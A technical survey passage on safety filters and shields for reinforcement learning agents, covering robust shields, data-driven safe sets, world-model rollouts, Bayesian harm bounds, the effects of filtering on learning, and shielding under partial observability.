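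*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also proves that no such algorithm exists for safety rules in general, because they are not robust. Changing a transition probability from 0 to $10^{-8}$ can change the probability of ever failing from 0 to 1. Discounting makes the problem learnable by giving distant failures almost no weight. This is also why the discounted critic underestimated the risk of the endless ledge.

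Prior knowledge about the transitions can remove the obstacle. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), earlier algorithms obtained guarantees by assuming that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or a lower limit $p_{\min}$ on every nonzero transition probability. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) explains that such a limit rules out arbitrarily rare transitions. For example, if $p_{\min} = 0.01$, any given possible transition appears at least once in 299 trials with at least 95% probability.

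### How many trials a small risk needs

If a policy fails with probability $r$ per trial, the probability that it completes $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-r)^n$. This falls below 5% when $r$ is more than about $3/n$. So after $n$ trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about $3/n$. Certifying a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 at that confidence takes about 30,000 trials if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does.

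A policy that only just meets the target, with a true risk of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a policy's true risk must be at most about 1.7 in a million, almost sixty times lower than the target.

The result also applies only to the tested policy under the tested conditions. A learning agent's policy changes, so its designer would have to repeat the testing after every update. The methods below therefore use data to learn about the environment, then derive a filter from what they learn that works for any task policy.

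### Shields for a range of models

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replaces each unknown transition probability with an interval and uses the worst probabilities within these intervals at every step. As with a known model, the agent declares a risk budget for each possible next state, but the average of these budgets must now stay within the current budget even under the worst-case probabilities. The bound $\beta$ on minimal risk must also hold in the worst case.

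They construct the intervals by sampling each action in each state many times in a simulator. They then apply the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to turn counts into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence.

Suppose the drone from the earlier examples has only one shortcut before the windy square. If the true crash probability is 0.1 on the shortcut and the same in the square, flying through both has a risk of 0.19, which is below a threshold of 0.2. The table shows what a robust shield allows if exactly one in ten trials at each place ends in a crash.

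| Trials at each place | Upper end of the 95% interval | How often the drone may take the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.176 | 16% of the time |
| 1,000 | 0.120 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.106 | 99% |

Each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both are correct with probability at least 90%. In a larger model, each interval must have a smaller chance of being wrong. With 100 states and 4 actions there are up to 40,000 transitions, so 95% confidence overall allows each interval only about a one-in-a-million chance of error. Keeping the intervals the same width then takes about six times as much data.

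If every interval contains the true probability, any policy that takes only actions the shield allows meets the threshold in the real environment. This guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals and covers both training and deployment.

The shield is also optimal for the worst case. If $\beta$ is exact, then for every policy that is safe under all the adversary's choices, the shield permits a copy that earns the same reward. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem for probabilistic shields, because here too the agent declares its budgets in advance. The shield may block a policy that is safe in the real environment but unsafe under other dynamics within the intervals, such as the policy that always takes the shortcut.

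Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound this loss of reward. Let $\eta$ be the largest model error for any state and action, measured as the distance between the true distribution over next states and the worst one allowed. Let $H$ be a limit on the expected number of steps until the run either fails or becomes permanently safe, and let $\kappa$ be how far below the threshold some policy can keep its worst-case risk. For undiscounted returns between $-B$ and $B$ and an exact $\beta$, the loss is at most

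$$2B \cdot \frac{\eta H}{\kappa + \eta H}.$$

With $H = 50$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, a model error of 0.001 allows a loss of half the range of returns, and an error of 0.00001 allows a loss of 1%. The theorem also assumes that the model includes exactly the transitions that are possible in the environment. If the shield uses a simplified state, the simplified history must determine the full one. The paper's general formula for $H$ is very pessimistic, giving $10^{11}$ steps for ten states and a minimum probability of 0.1.

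#### Transitions that never appeared

If a transition never appears in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval for its probability runs from 0 to 0.0037. Without further knowledge, the shield would have to treat every action as if it might lead straight to failure with probability 0.0037. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every nonzero transition probability. In the second case, they add up the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states observed. If the total exceeds $1 - p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, which is too small for another transition.

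This check can require a lot of data. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and 95% intervals, an action that always leads to the same state passes after 368 trials. An action with two equally likely outcomes needs about 38,000, because the uncertainty in the two intervals adds up.

In tests on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, the team took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and set the overall confidence to 95%. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the team could build them. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no policy met the threshold in the worst case, so no shield existed. Shields that treated observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level with small and moderate samples. The support for the robust shields' safety comes mainly from the theorem, because the team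 measured safety over only 15 episodes for each of three training runs, and even 45 episodes without a failure would only show that the risk is below about 6%.

*RECREG* gives an explicit data requirement for its own shield, which uses a learned model and a safe backup policy. It assumes that any action whose risk exceeds the limit already shows that much risk within $H$ steps. Up to a constant factor, the agent must try every action in every state

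$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times, where $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error in the estimated risk. With 100 states, 4 actions, $H = 20$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 3.6 billion trials for each state and action. The theorem does not explain how to collect these data safely.

### Growing a safe set from data

Intervals for separate transitions are impractical when there are very many states. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume that the environment is a linear MDP. This means that the designer knows $d$ features $\phi_1(x,u),\dots,\phi_d(x,u)$ of a state $x$ and action $u$, and that the probability of landing in any set $A$ has the form

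$$P(A \mid x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x,u)\,\nu_i(A)$$

with unknown weights $\nu_i(A)$. The dynamics themselves can be nonlinear. For any given set, the agent needs to learn only $d$ numbers, and data from one state also inform its estimates for others.

The method looks for a probabilistic controlled invariant set, a set of non-failure states from which some policy can keep the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. It works backwards from the last step. At each stage, it fits the probability of staying inside by least squares and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty:

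$$\text{lower estimate} = \hat\theta \cdot \phi(x,u) - \beta_{\text{conf}}\,\sigma(x,u).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the fitted weights, $\sigma$ is large where data are scarce, and $\beta_{\text{conf}}$ sets the confidence level. If every lower estimate is below the true value, the method keeps only states that qualify. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least $\eta$ for a set chosen in advance, provided each backward stage uses its own independent data.

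However, the method normally has to search for the set, which introduces a selection effect. If a designer tests 100 unsafe sets on independent data and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use some data to grow a candidate set and fresh data to certify it. The candidate is fixed before certification, so the theorem applies to the certification data, and the probability of certifying a set that does not qualify is at most $1-\eta$.

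The certification data must come from fresh runs with a policy that does not depend on the learner, and each new candidate needs its own data. The chance of an error also accumulates over updates. If each certification holds with confidence $\eta = 0.99$, the probability that fifty certifications are all correct is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. The agent also needs an initial safe set, because it has to act before it can build a better one.

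The online version of the method uses $N = 1$, so $\epsilon$ limits the risk of leaving the set on a single step. Even with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the probability of leaving the set at some point during 4,000 steps could be as high as 98% under this guarantee. For larger $N$, the method certifies an action assuming that a suitable continuation follows, so an agent cannot freely combine certified actions from different stages.

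Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to build momentum to climb a hill. They used 108 features and ran each of two learning algorithms 30 times, with and without the shield.

| Learning algorithm | Runs with no unsafe step, without and with shield | Runs that reached the goal, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (deep Q-learning) | 9 and 30 out of 30 | 23 and 28 out of 30 |
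| SARSA | 9 and 30 out of 30 | 23 and 20 out of 30 |

Thirty runs without an unsafe step show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of runs are unsafe. Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the allowance for uncertainty by hand, so the theorem's confidence level does not apply to these runs. The method also requires a finite set of actions. For continuous states it requires a grid, which limits it to systems with few variables.

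### Backup plans in a learned model

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics for a version of model predictive shielding. At each step of the prediction, the model gives an ellipsoid of likely states instead of a single state. The filter allows the task policy's action if every ellipsoid avoids the failure set and the last one lies inside a known invariant set.

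The designer must supply a linear backup policy and a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves under this policy, whatever the disturbance. Both require some knowledge of the supposedly unknown dynamics. For a hopping robot, the backup policy was derived from the simulator's equations.

As in *RECREG*, the risks $\epsilon_t$ permitted at each step add up over a run. For the hopping robot, permitting $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$ at each of 1,000 steps gives a safety probability of at least 90%. This bound holds with probability $1-\delta$, the confidence that the model's errors stay within its stated uncertainty. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics and predicted distributions close enough to Gaussian for the ellipsoids to describe them.

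The published formula for the ellipsoids understates the risk when the system has several state variables, because it takes the radius from a one-dimensional normal distribution. For a cart with a pole, which has four variables, an ellipsoid meant to exclude the state with probability 0.00001 excludes it with probability 0.0011. The radius is adequate for a single flat boundary, where only one direction matters, but in general the designer needs a larger one.

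The analytic calculation avoids sampling, which would take about 460,000 simulated futures for each action the filter checks to certify a risk of 0.00001 with 99% confidence. The paper prints 46,000, but its formula gives ten times as many.

In all ten test environments, the shielded agents had no safety violations at the end of training, averaged over five runs. Some violations occurred early in training, before the models were well calibrated. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot collected the full reward for staying upright but never executed the task policy's actions. The paper attributes such results to the quality of the backup policy and the small size of the verified set. It also reports that the computation becomes demanding above about 20 state variables.

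### Simulating futures in a world model

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations, to filter the actions of agents that learn from camera images. Before each action, the filter simulates $m$ possible futures under the task policy and computes the share that contain a violation within $n$ steps. If the share is too high, a backup policy takes over.

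Their theorem states when this share is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, with confidence $1-\delta$. In every state, the KL divergence between the real and the learned distribution over next states must be at most $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$, and the number of simulations must satisfy

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The proof allots half of the permitted error $\epsilon$ to sampling and half to the learned model. By Pinsker's inequality, the condition on the KL divergence limits the model's error in any probability to $\epsilon/(2n)$ per step, which adds up to at most $\epsilon/2$ over $n$ steps.

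With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the filter needs 2,952 simulations per check, which a fast computer can manage. The condition on the model is much harder to meet. For a 20-step horizon and normally distributed outcomes, the predicted mean may be off by at most 0.25% of a standard deviation in every state, but training reduces the average divergence in states the agent visits. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and suggest it may only have to hold in states relevant to safety.

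Even an exact estimate would not guarantee safety, because the filter predicts what happens if the task policy continues, not whether the backup policy can still prevent a failure. The backup policy is also learned, and the filter is safe after a takeover only if that policy has already converged.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. The table compares five-run averages for their simplest version and for an agent that uses the same kind of world model with a Lagrangian penalty.

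| Task and training length | Violations, shield and penalty | Final return, shield and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | 9,354 and 24,996 | 17.3 and 19.2 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | 29,720 and 52,157 | 10.6 and 15.8 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | 11,423 and 28,639 | 8.9 and 11.2 |

The shield prevented many violations, but thousands remained, so these results support using the method to reduce harm during training but not to guarantee safety.

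### Hypotheses that are cautious but still plausible

All the methods so far assume a particular kind of model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead consider a list of complete theories of the environment. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers to a posterior weight according to how well the theory predicts the data.

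Bengio and colleagues filter actions using the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that remains plausible, rather than the average across theories. Suppose ten plausible theories have equal weight, and nine predict no harm from an action while one predicts harm with probability 0.8. The average is 0.08, so a filter that used the average with a limit of 0.1 would allow the action, even though the probability of harm is 0.8 if the tenth theory is true. A filter that used the highest prediction with the same limit would block it.

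The method ranks theories by posterior weight and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P^*$, where $P^*$ is the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability predicted by a plausible theory, for any action.

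The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight. This inverse starts at $1/P^*$ and never increases on average, because the true theory generates the data. By a standard inequality for such processes, the probability that it ever reaches $1/(\delta P^*)$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight stays at or above $\delta P^*$, which is more than $\alpha$. The true theory then stays on the list, and the highest prediction is at least as high as the true theory's prediction. The proof does not require independent data, so the agent's policy can change as it learns.

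For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a version without $\alpha$. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed.

These bounds do not solve the two-button problem. If the left button is fatal under one theory and the right button is fatal under another, both theories stay on the list until somebody presses a button. Until then, the filter rejects both buttons, which is safe only if doing nothing is safe.

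The same caution appeared in an experiment with ten actions and 1,024 equally weighted theories. An action "exploded" and ended the episode if its reward was too high, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound also applies only to each action separately, so the risk adds up over an episode. Even a filter given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 0.1, since 25 actions with that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

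The guarantee requires the true theory to have some prior weight. If every theory on the list predicts no chance of harm at an icy bend, the highest prediction of harm there is zero, however dangerous the bend is. The proof also requires the list of theories to be countable. A prior spread over a continuous range, such as all possible friction values, gives each exact value a weight of zero, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

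In a realistic environment, a computer could only approximate the posterior weights and the search for the most cautious theory. Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to make these approximations. They leave open how to correct for the networks' errors, including when an agent learns to propose actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

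## Does filtering lower performance or disturb learning?

In tests by Heck and colleagues, the classical shield blocked up to 98% of the actions that reward-trained agents chose, but those agents had learned their tasks without the shield. An agent that has never been corrected may keep heading for a place that the filter will not let it enter. The high blocking rate therefore may not support many engineers' expectation that a filter lowers reward and makes learning harder.

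*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes chattering, in which the controller drives towards the edge of the safe region, the filter pushes the system back, and the cycle repeats. Chattering lowers reward and can cause a failure, because the error bounds behind the filter's guarantee may not hold for such rapid changes of input.

Oh and colleagues prove that filtering does not have to reduce reward. If the filter blocks only the actions it must to keep the agent safe, and the agent trains with the filter in place, the agent can earn as much reward as the best safe policy.

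### The filtered process

Oh and colleagues treat the filter $\phi$ as part of the environment. The filtered process is an MDP whose states are those in the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$. Its actions are the agent's proposals, and its transitions and rewards are

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)).$$

The agent can learn without any information about the filter. If the agent steers a car toward a wall and the filter turns the wheel, the agent learns that steering toward walls makes the car turn.

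Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that

- the filter is perfect, so it makes every proposal safe and leaves safe proposals unchanged;
- every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$;
- rewards are bounded, and the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time.

Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, for the same reason as with the classical shield. Any learning algorithm that converges in every discounted MDP with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered process, because the filtered process is such an MDP. If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, running it through the same filter gives a safe policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return in the original environment.

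### Why the best values agree

The proof of the last claim compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered process, the best value satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A} \big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)] \big\}.$$

In the original environment, an agent restricted to safe actions has the best value

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a] \big\}.$$

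The filter maps every proposal to a safe action, so for any given $V$ the first maximum cannot exceed the second. It also leaves safe actions unchanged, so the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it, and the first maximum cannot be lower than the second. The two right-hand sides are therefore equal. Both updates are contractions with factor $\gamma$, so they have the same unique solution.

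A policy's expected return in the filtered process also equals the expected return of its filtered behaviour in the original environment, because the executed actions have the same probabilities in both. Any shortfall $\varepsilon$ is therefore unchanged.

The proof also works for some imperfect filters. It requires the filter to turn every proposal into a safe action and to be able to produce every safe action from some proposal. For example, if safe actions range from 0 to 0.2 and proposals from 0 to 1, a filter that multiplies every proposal by 0.2 preserves the best value, although it changes almost every proposal.

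Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a similar result for risk budgets, whereas SAILR's reward bound includes a loss for interventions.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. A simulated two-wheeled car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall in one task, and drive fast along a circle inside a square wall in the other. They trained a safety critic and a backup policy, then used them to build two filters. The value-based filter uses only the critic. The rollout filter works like model predictive shielding, with a horizon of 100 steps and a near stop as the safe end state.

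Five agents per method trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The rollout filter prevented every violation across all 1.25 million steps. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with constrained policy optimisation or unfiltered soft actor-critic. By the end of training, agents with either filter earned at least as much reward as agents trained by those two methods. On the circle task, agents with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, probably because the filter prevented many unproductive collisions with the wall.

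Training the backup policy took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the goal task, and the violation counts exclude those steps. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout filter rejects any action after which its backup policy cannot stop in time, even if a better policy could stay safe. The tests therefore show that an imperfect filter can be permissive enough in practice, at least on these two tasks.

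### Where reward is still lost

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, which may earn much less than the best policy overall. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. The direct route takes 5 steps but crosses a forbidden area, and the shortest safe detour takes 12.

| Training | Deployment | What the robot does | Value at the start |
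|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | Crosses the forbidden area | 5.90 |
| No filter | Perfect filter | Gets stuck at the edge of the area | 0 |
| Perfect filter | Perfect filter | Takes the 12-step detour | 2.82 |
| Overcautious filter | Overcautious filter | Takes a 20-step detour | 1.22 |

The safety rule itself causes the drop from 5.90 to 2.82, which affects every safe policy. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports an experiment in which the safety rule accounted for nearly all the lost reward. A simulated half-cheetah with a speed limit earned about 10,200 without a filter, but it broke the limit on 98% of steps. With the paper's filter, it earned about 2,700 and kept to the limit. It also earned about 2,700 with two methods that trained it to obey by penalising violations instead of using a filter.

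The value of 0 in the second row comes from training without the filter. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of training task policies without FAITH's filter. The return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 for a simulated car that had to follow a circle, and from −220.6 to −230.5 for a point mass on a line, which earns the most reward outside its permitted range.

The last row covers a filter that certifies a set smaller than $\Omega^*$. The proof still holds with the smaller set in place of $\Omega^*$, but the agent matches only the best policy that stays inside that set. Zhang and colleagues' point mass experiment illustrates both cases. The best possible return was −219.37, and a policy trained through an exact barrier filter reached −219.40. A barrier based on a simplified model gave only −241.4. Making that barrier more lenient raised the return to −187.5 but made every run unsafe, so a high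 return with a filter is not evidence that the filter is good.

FAITH also departs from the theorem's assumptions by changing its filter while the task policy learns. This seems to have had little effect, since new policies trained with the finished filter scored −221.1 with the point mass and 18.5 with the car.

### Which learning rules stay correct

Convergence in the limit does not determine how fast the algorithm learns, and Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work. The convergence claim also assumes that the algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration, hold in the filtered process. A filter can speed up learning, as on the circle task, but it can also stop it altogether. Whether a filter stops learning depends on how the algorithm computes its updates.

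Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, found that Q-learning can become suboptimal when a filter executes the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. Suppose actions up to 0.2 are safe, and the critic assigns a value of 10 to the action 0.8, 1 to 0.2 and 5 to 0.05. The agent proposes 0.8 and the filter executes 0.2, although 0.05 is also safe and has a higher value. The remedy is to choose the highest-valued safe action, and to apply the same restriction to the next action in the critic's update. If the critic is exact for safe actions, the resulting policy is the best safe one, even if the critic's values for unsafe actions are wrong. The agent cannot learn those values because it never executes unsafe actions.

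Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most increases the expected return $J$. For a deterministic policy, Gros and colleagues show that the correct direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a A(s,a)\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage under the filtered policy and $a$ is the executed action. The matrix $M$ describes how the executed action moves when the proposal moves. If the proposal is strictly inside the safe set, $M$ is the identity and changes nothing. If the filter moves the proposal onto a flat boundary, $M$ keeps only the part of the change that runs along the boundary. An algorithm that leaves out $M$ generally gets a biased gradient.

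For a random policy, no matrix is needed, but the algorithm must use the right action in each place:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{proposed}} \mid s)\; A(s, a_{\text{executed}})\big].$$

The first factor is the score, the direction that makes the proposed action more likely. Computing it from the executed action instead gives wrong updates. If proposals are normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, and the filter replaces nearly all of them with 0.2, the score for the mean would be $(0.2-0.8)/0.1^2 = -60$ at nearly every step. Good outcomes would then pull the mean strongly towards 0.2 and bad outcomes would push it away, although small changes to the mean do not affect the outcomes. The usual rule for shields, to credit the reward to the executed action, therefore suits Q-learning but not the score in a policy gradient.

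Both gradient results require regularity conditions on the constraints. The result for random policies also requires that the projection itself not depend on $\theta$.

### The projection in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a projection. If the projection is part of the environment, the critic learns the values of proposed actions and the learning algorithm does not change. If the projection is part of the policy, the critic learns the values of executed actions and the algorithm differentiates through the projection, which introduces the matrix $M$.

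Both designs provably have the same best value if the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so that the closest safe action is unique. For some algorithms with random policies, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), even the individual updates are identical, because the critic takes only states as input. The choice of design matters for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient).

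### Action aliasing

Both designs suffer from action aliasing, in which the filter maps different proposals to the same executed action. Suppose again that actions up to 0.2 are safe and the policy proposes 0.8, and that executing action $a$ gives a reward of $-(a-0.1)^2$. The best action, 0.1, is safe, but the filter executes 0.2, which gives a reward of −0.01. Proposing 0.79 or 0.5 would give the same reward.

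- With the projection in the environment, an exact critic gives every proposal above 0.2 the same value. Its slope at 0.8 is zero, so the policy does not move.
- With the projection in the policy, the critic's slope at the executed action is −0.2, which correctly indicates that a lower action would be better. But moving the proposal does not move the executed action, so $M$ is zero and so is the product.

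The policy therefore keeps proposing 0.8 and never reaches 0.1. The corrections of Gros and colleagues do not help, because the true gradient here is zero.

Randomness helps if it is large enough. With a standard deviation of 0.3 around 0.8, about 2.3% of proposals fall below 0.2, and their rewards show that lower actions can be better. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about one proposal in a billion falls below 0.2.

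Aliasing does no harm if the action at the boundary is already the best safe one. When actions have several components, projecting onto a flat boundary removes only the learning signal perpendicular to the boundary. A filter that hands control to a fixed backup policy removes more of the signal. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that the executed action then does not depend on the task policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention.

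Markgraf and colleagues argue that aliasing is usually less harmful with the projection in the environment. A neural network critic is rarely perfectly flat, and its errors can leave a useful slope, whereas the zero in $M$ is exact. Kushwaha and Biron found that the critic can still become flat enough to stop learning. With the filter in the environment, four of the ten agents they trained to control a cart with a pole never learned the task. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's values varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

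### Restoring the signal

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty $w\,(a - \phi(a))^2$ from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action $a$ to $\phi(a)$. In the example with $w = 0.5$, proposing 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.18. The penalty's slope there is 0.6, so training lowers the proposed action. Below 0.2 the penalty is zero, and the ordinary reward moves the policy to 0.1.

The penalty does not lower the best achievable return, since an agent can propose the best safe policy's actions directly and never incur the penalty. But an agent that varies its actions at random will sometimes incur it near the boundary, so it has an incentive to stay away even when the best actions are there.

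With $w = 0.3$ and corrections measured relative to half the action range, all four of Kushwaha and Biron's stalled runs recovered. Their returns rose from 8–32 to 134–137, about the same as in the healthy runs. With $w = 1$, one run recovered only partly. The critic also has to rate the same kind of action that the policy outputs. When they kept the penalty but trained the critic on executed actions while the policy still output proposed actions, one run in ten stalled.

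When the projection is part of the policy, a penalty on the reward cannot fix $M$. Some earlier methods add the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions directly to the policy's training loss, which moves proposals to the boundary but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the penalty critic, which predicts the discounted sum of future corrections for each proposal. Because it also accounts for later corrections, it can move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

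They tested all these variants with TD3 on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each. The table shows average returns, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the result with the best of four penalty weights, which somewhat overstates the remedies' performance.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
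|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Balancing a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Heating a building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the projection in the policy performed clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it matched or beat the environment design with a penalty on every task, according to statistical tests. But it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because the algorithm must differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update.

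The penalty weight must be chosen carefully because it can lower or raise the return. On the pendulum task, a weight of 2 lowered the return of the environment design from −11.5 to −45.5. With A2C on the same task, a weight of 0.5 raised the return from −177 to −25 and cut the average number of interventions from 170 to fewer than one.

A penalty also affects how much the agent relies on its filter. In Oh and colleagues' filtered process, unsafe proposals are not penalized, so even an optimal policy may keep making them, and the filter has to stay in place after training. Kushwaha and Biron switched off the filter for quadrotor policies that had been trained with a penalty. In each task, an average of at most 2.1% of episodes violated a constraint that the filter had enforced.

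## Do the guarantees hold when the filter sees only part of the state?

Suppose a fixed-wing drone, which cannot stop in the air, flies through a canyon with two forks that look identical to its camera. Only the left branch is open at fork A, and only the right branch is open at fork B. A filter that receives the drone's position can keep it safe at either fork. A filter that receives only the current camera image has to treat both forks alike, so whichever branch it allows is fatal at one of them.

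Memory can help the filter choose the right branch. Suppose the drone first crosses a wide basin, where it can circle indefinitely and where a marker on the ground identifies the canyon. A filter that stores the marker reading can use it to determine which branch to allow. The filter must also keep the drone in the basin until the drone has read the marker. An ordinary shield would let the drone leave early, because leaving leads to fork A or fork B, and both are in the maximal safe set.

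### Tracking every state the system could be in

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation $z$, with probability $O(z \mid s)$, instead of the state $s$ itself. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combine deep reinforcement learning with a shield for such processes. The shield keeps a set $B$ of all the states that fit the actions and observations so far, called the belief support. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new set is

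$$B' = \{s' : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B\}.$$

A set of states is winning if some policy that uses only the observations can avoid failure from every state in the set. The shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a winning set. In the canyon, the set containing both forks is not winning, so the shield keeps the drone circling until it has read the marker.

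The shield can work without the probabilities of the states in $B$. A policy's overall failure probability is the average of its failure probabilities from the individual states, weighted by how likely each state is. If all the weights are positive, this average is zero only when the failure probability from every state is zero.

The safety proof is the same as for the fully observed shield, but uses sets of states instead of single states. The tracked set always contains the true state. If the initial set is winning and the policy takes only allowed actions, the tracked set never contains a failure state, so the policy fails with probability zero both during and after training.

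As before, the model must include every transition that can really occur, and it may include extra ones. One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct. The theorem also assumes that the model describes the observations correctly. If the drone can misread a worn marker and the model omits this possibility, the filter may rule out the fork where the drone actually is and approve the fatal branch.

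A shield that only prevents failure may still let the agent enter a dead end, a state from which it can never reach its goal. Carr and colleagues therefore build shields that also keep the goal reachable. These shields require a model with exactly the real transitions, because a transition that exists only in the model could make the goal seem reachable from a dead end. With such a shield, the agent reaches the goal with probability one if it keeps trying every allowed action.

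### What the shield costs and how it performs

With $n$ states, up to $2^n - 1$ different sets are possible, which is about 137 billion for 37 states. Deciding whether a policy can satisfy such a rule with certainty takes exponential time in the worst case. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) notes that a little memory is often enough in practice, and uses a solver for logical formulas to find small policies. Carr and colleagues used the same kind of solver to compute shields for six grid worlds with 37 to 5,976 states, which took 2 to 167 seconds.

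The table shows how often agents broke the safety rule over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six grid worlds. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

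Giving the agent the set of possible states, without blocking any actions, sped up learning but did not make the agent safe. In one grid world, the agent observed only whether it was on a trap or at the exit, and each move carried it an uncertain distance. An unshielded agent moved south because this led to high reward from most of its possible positions, and it hit a trap.

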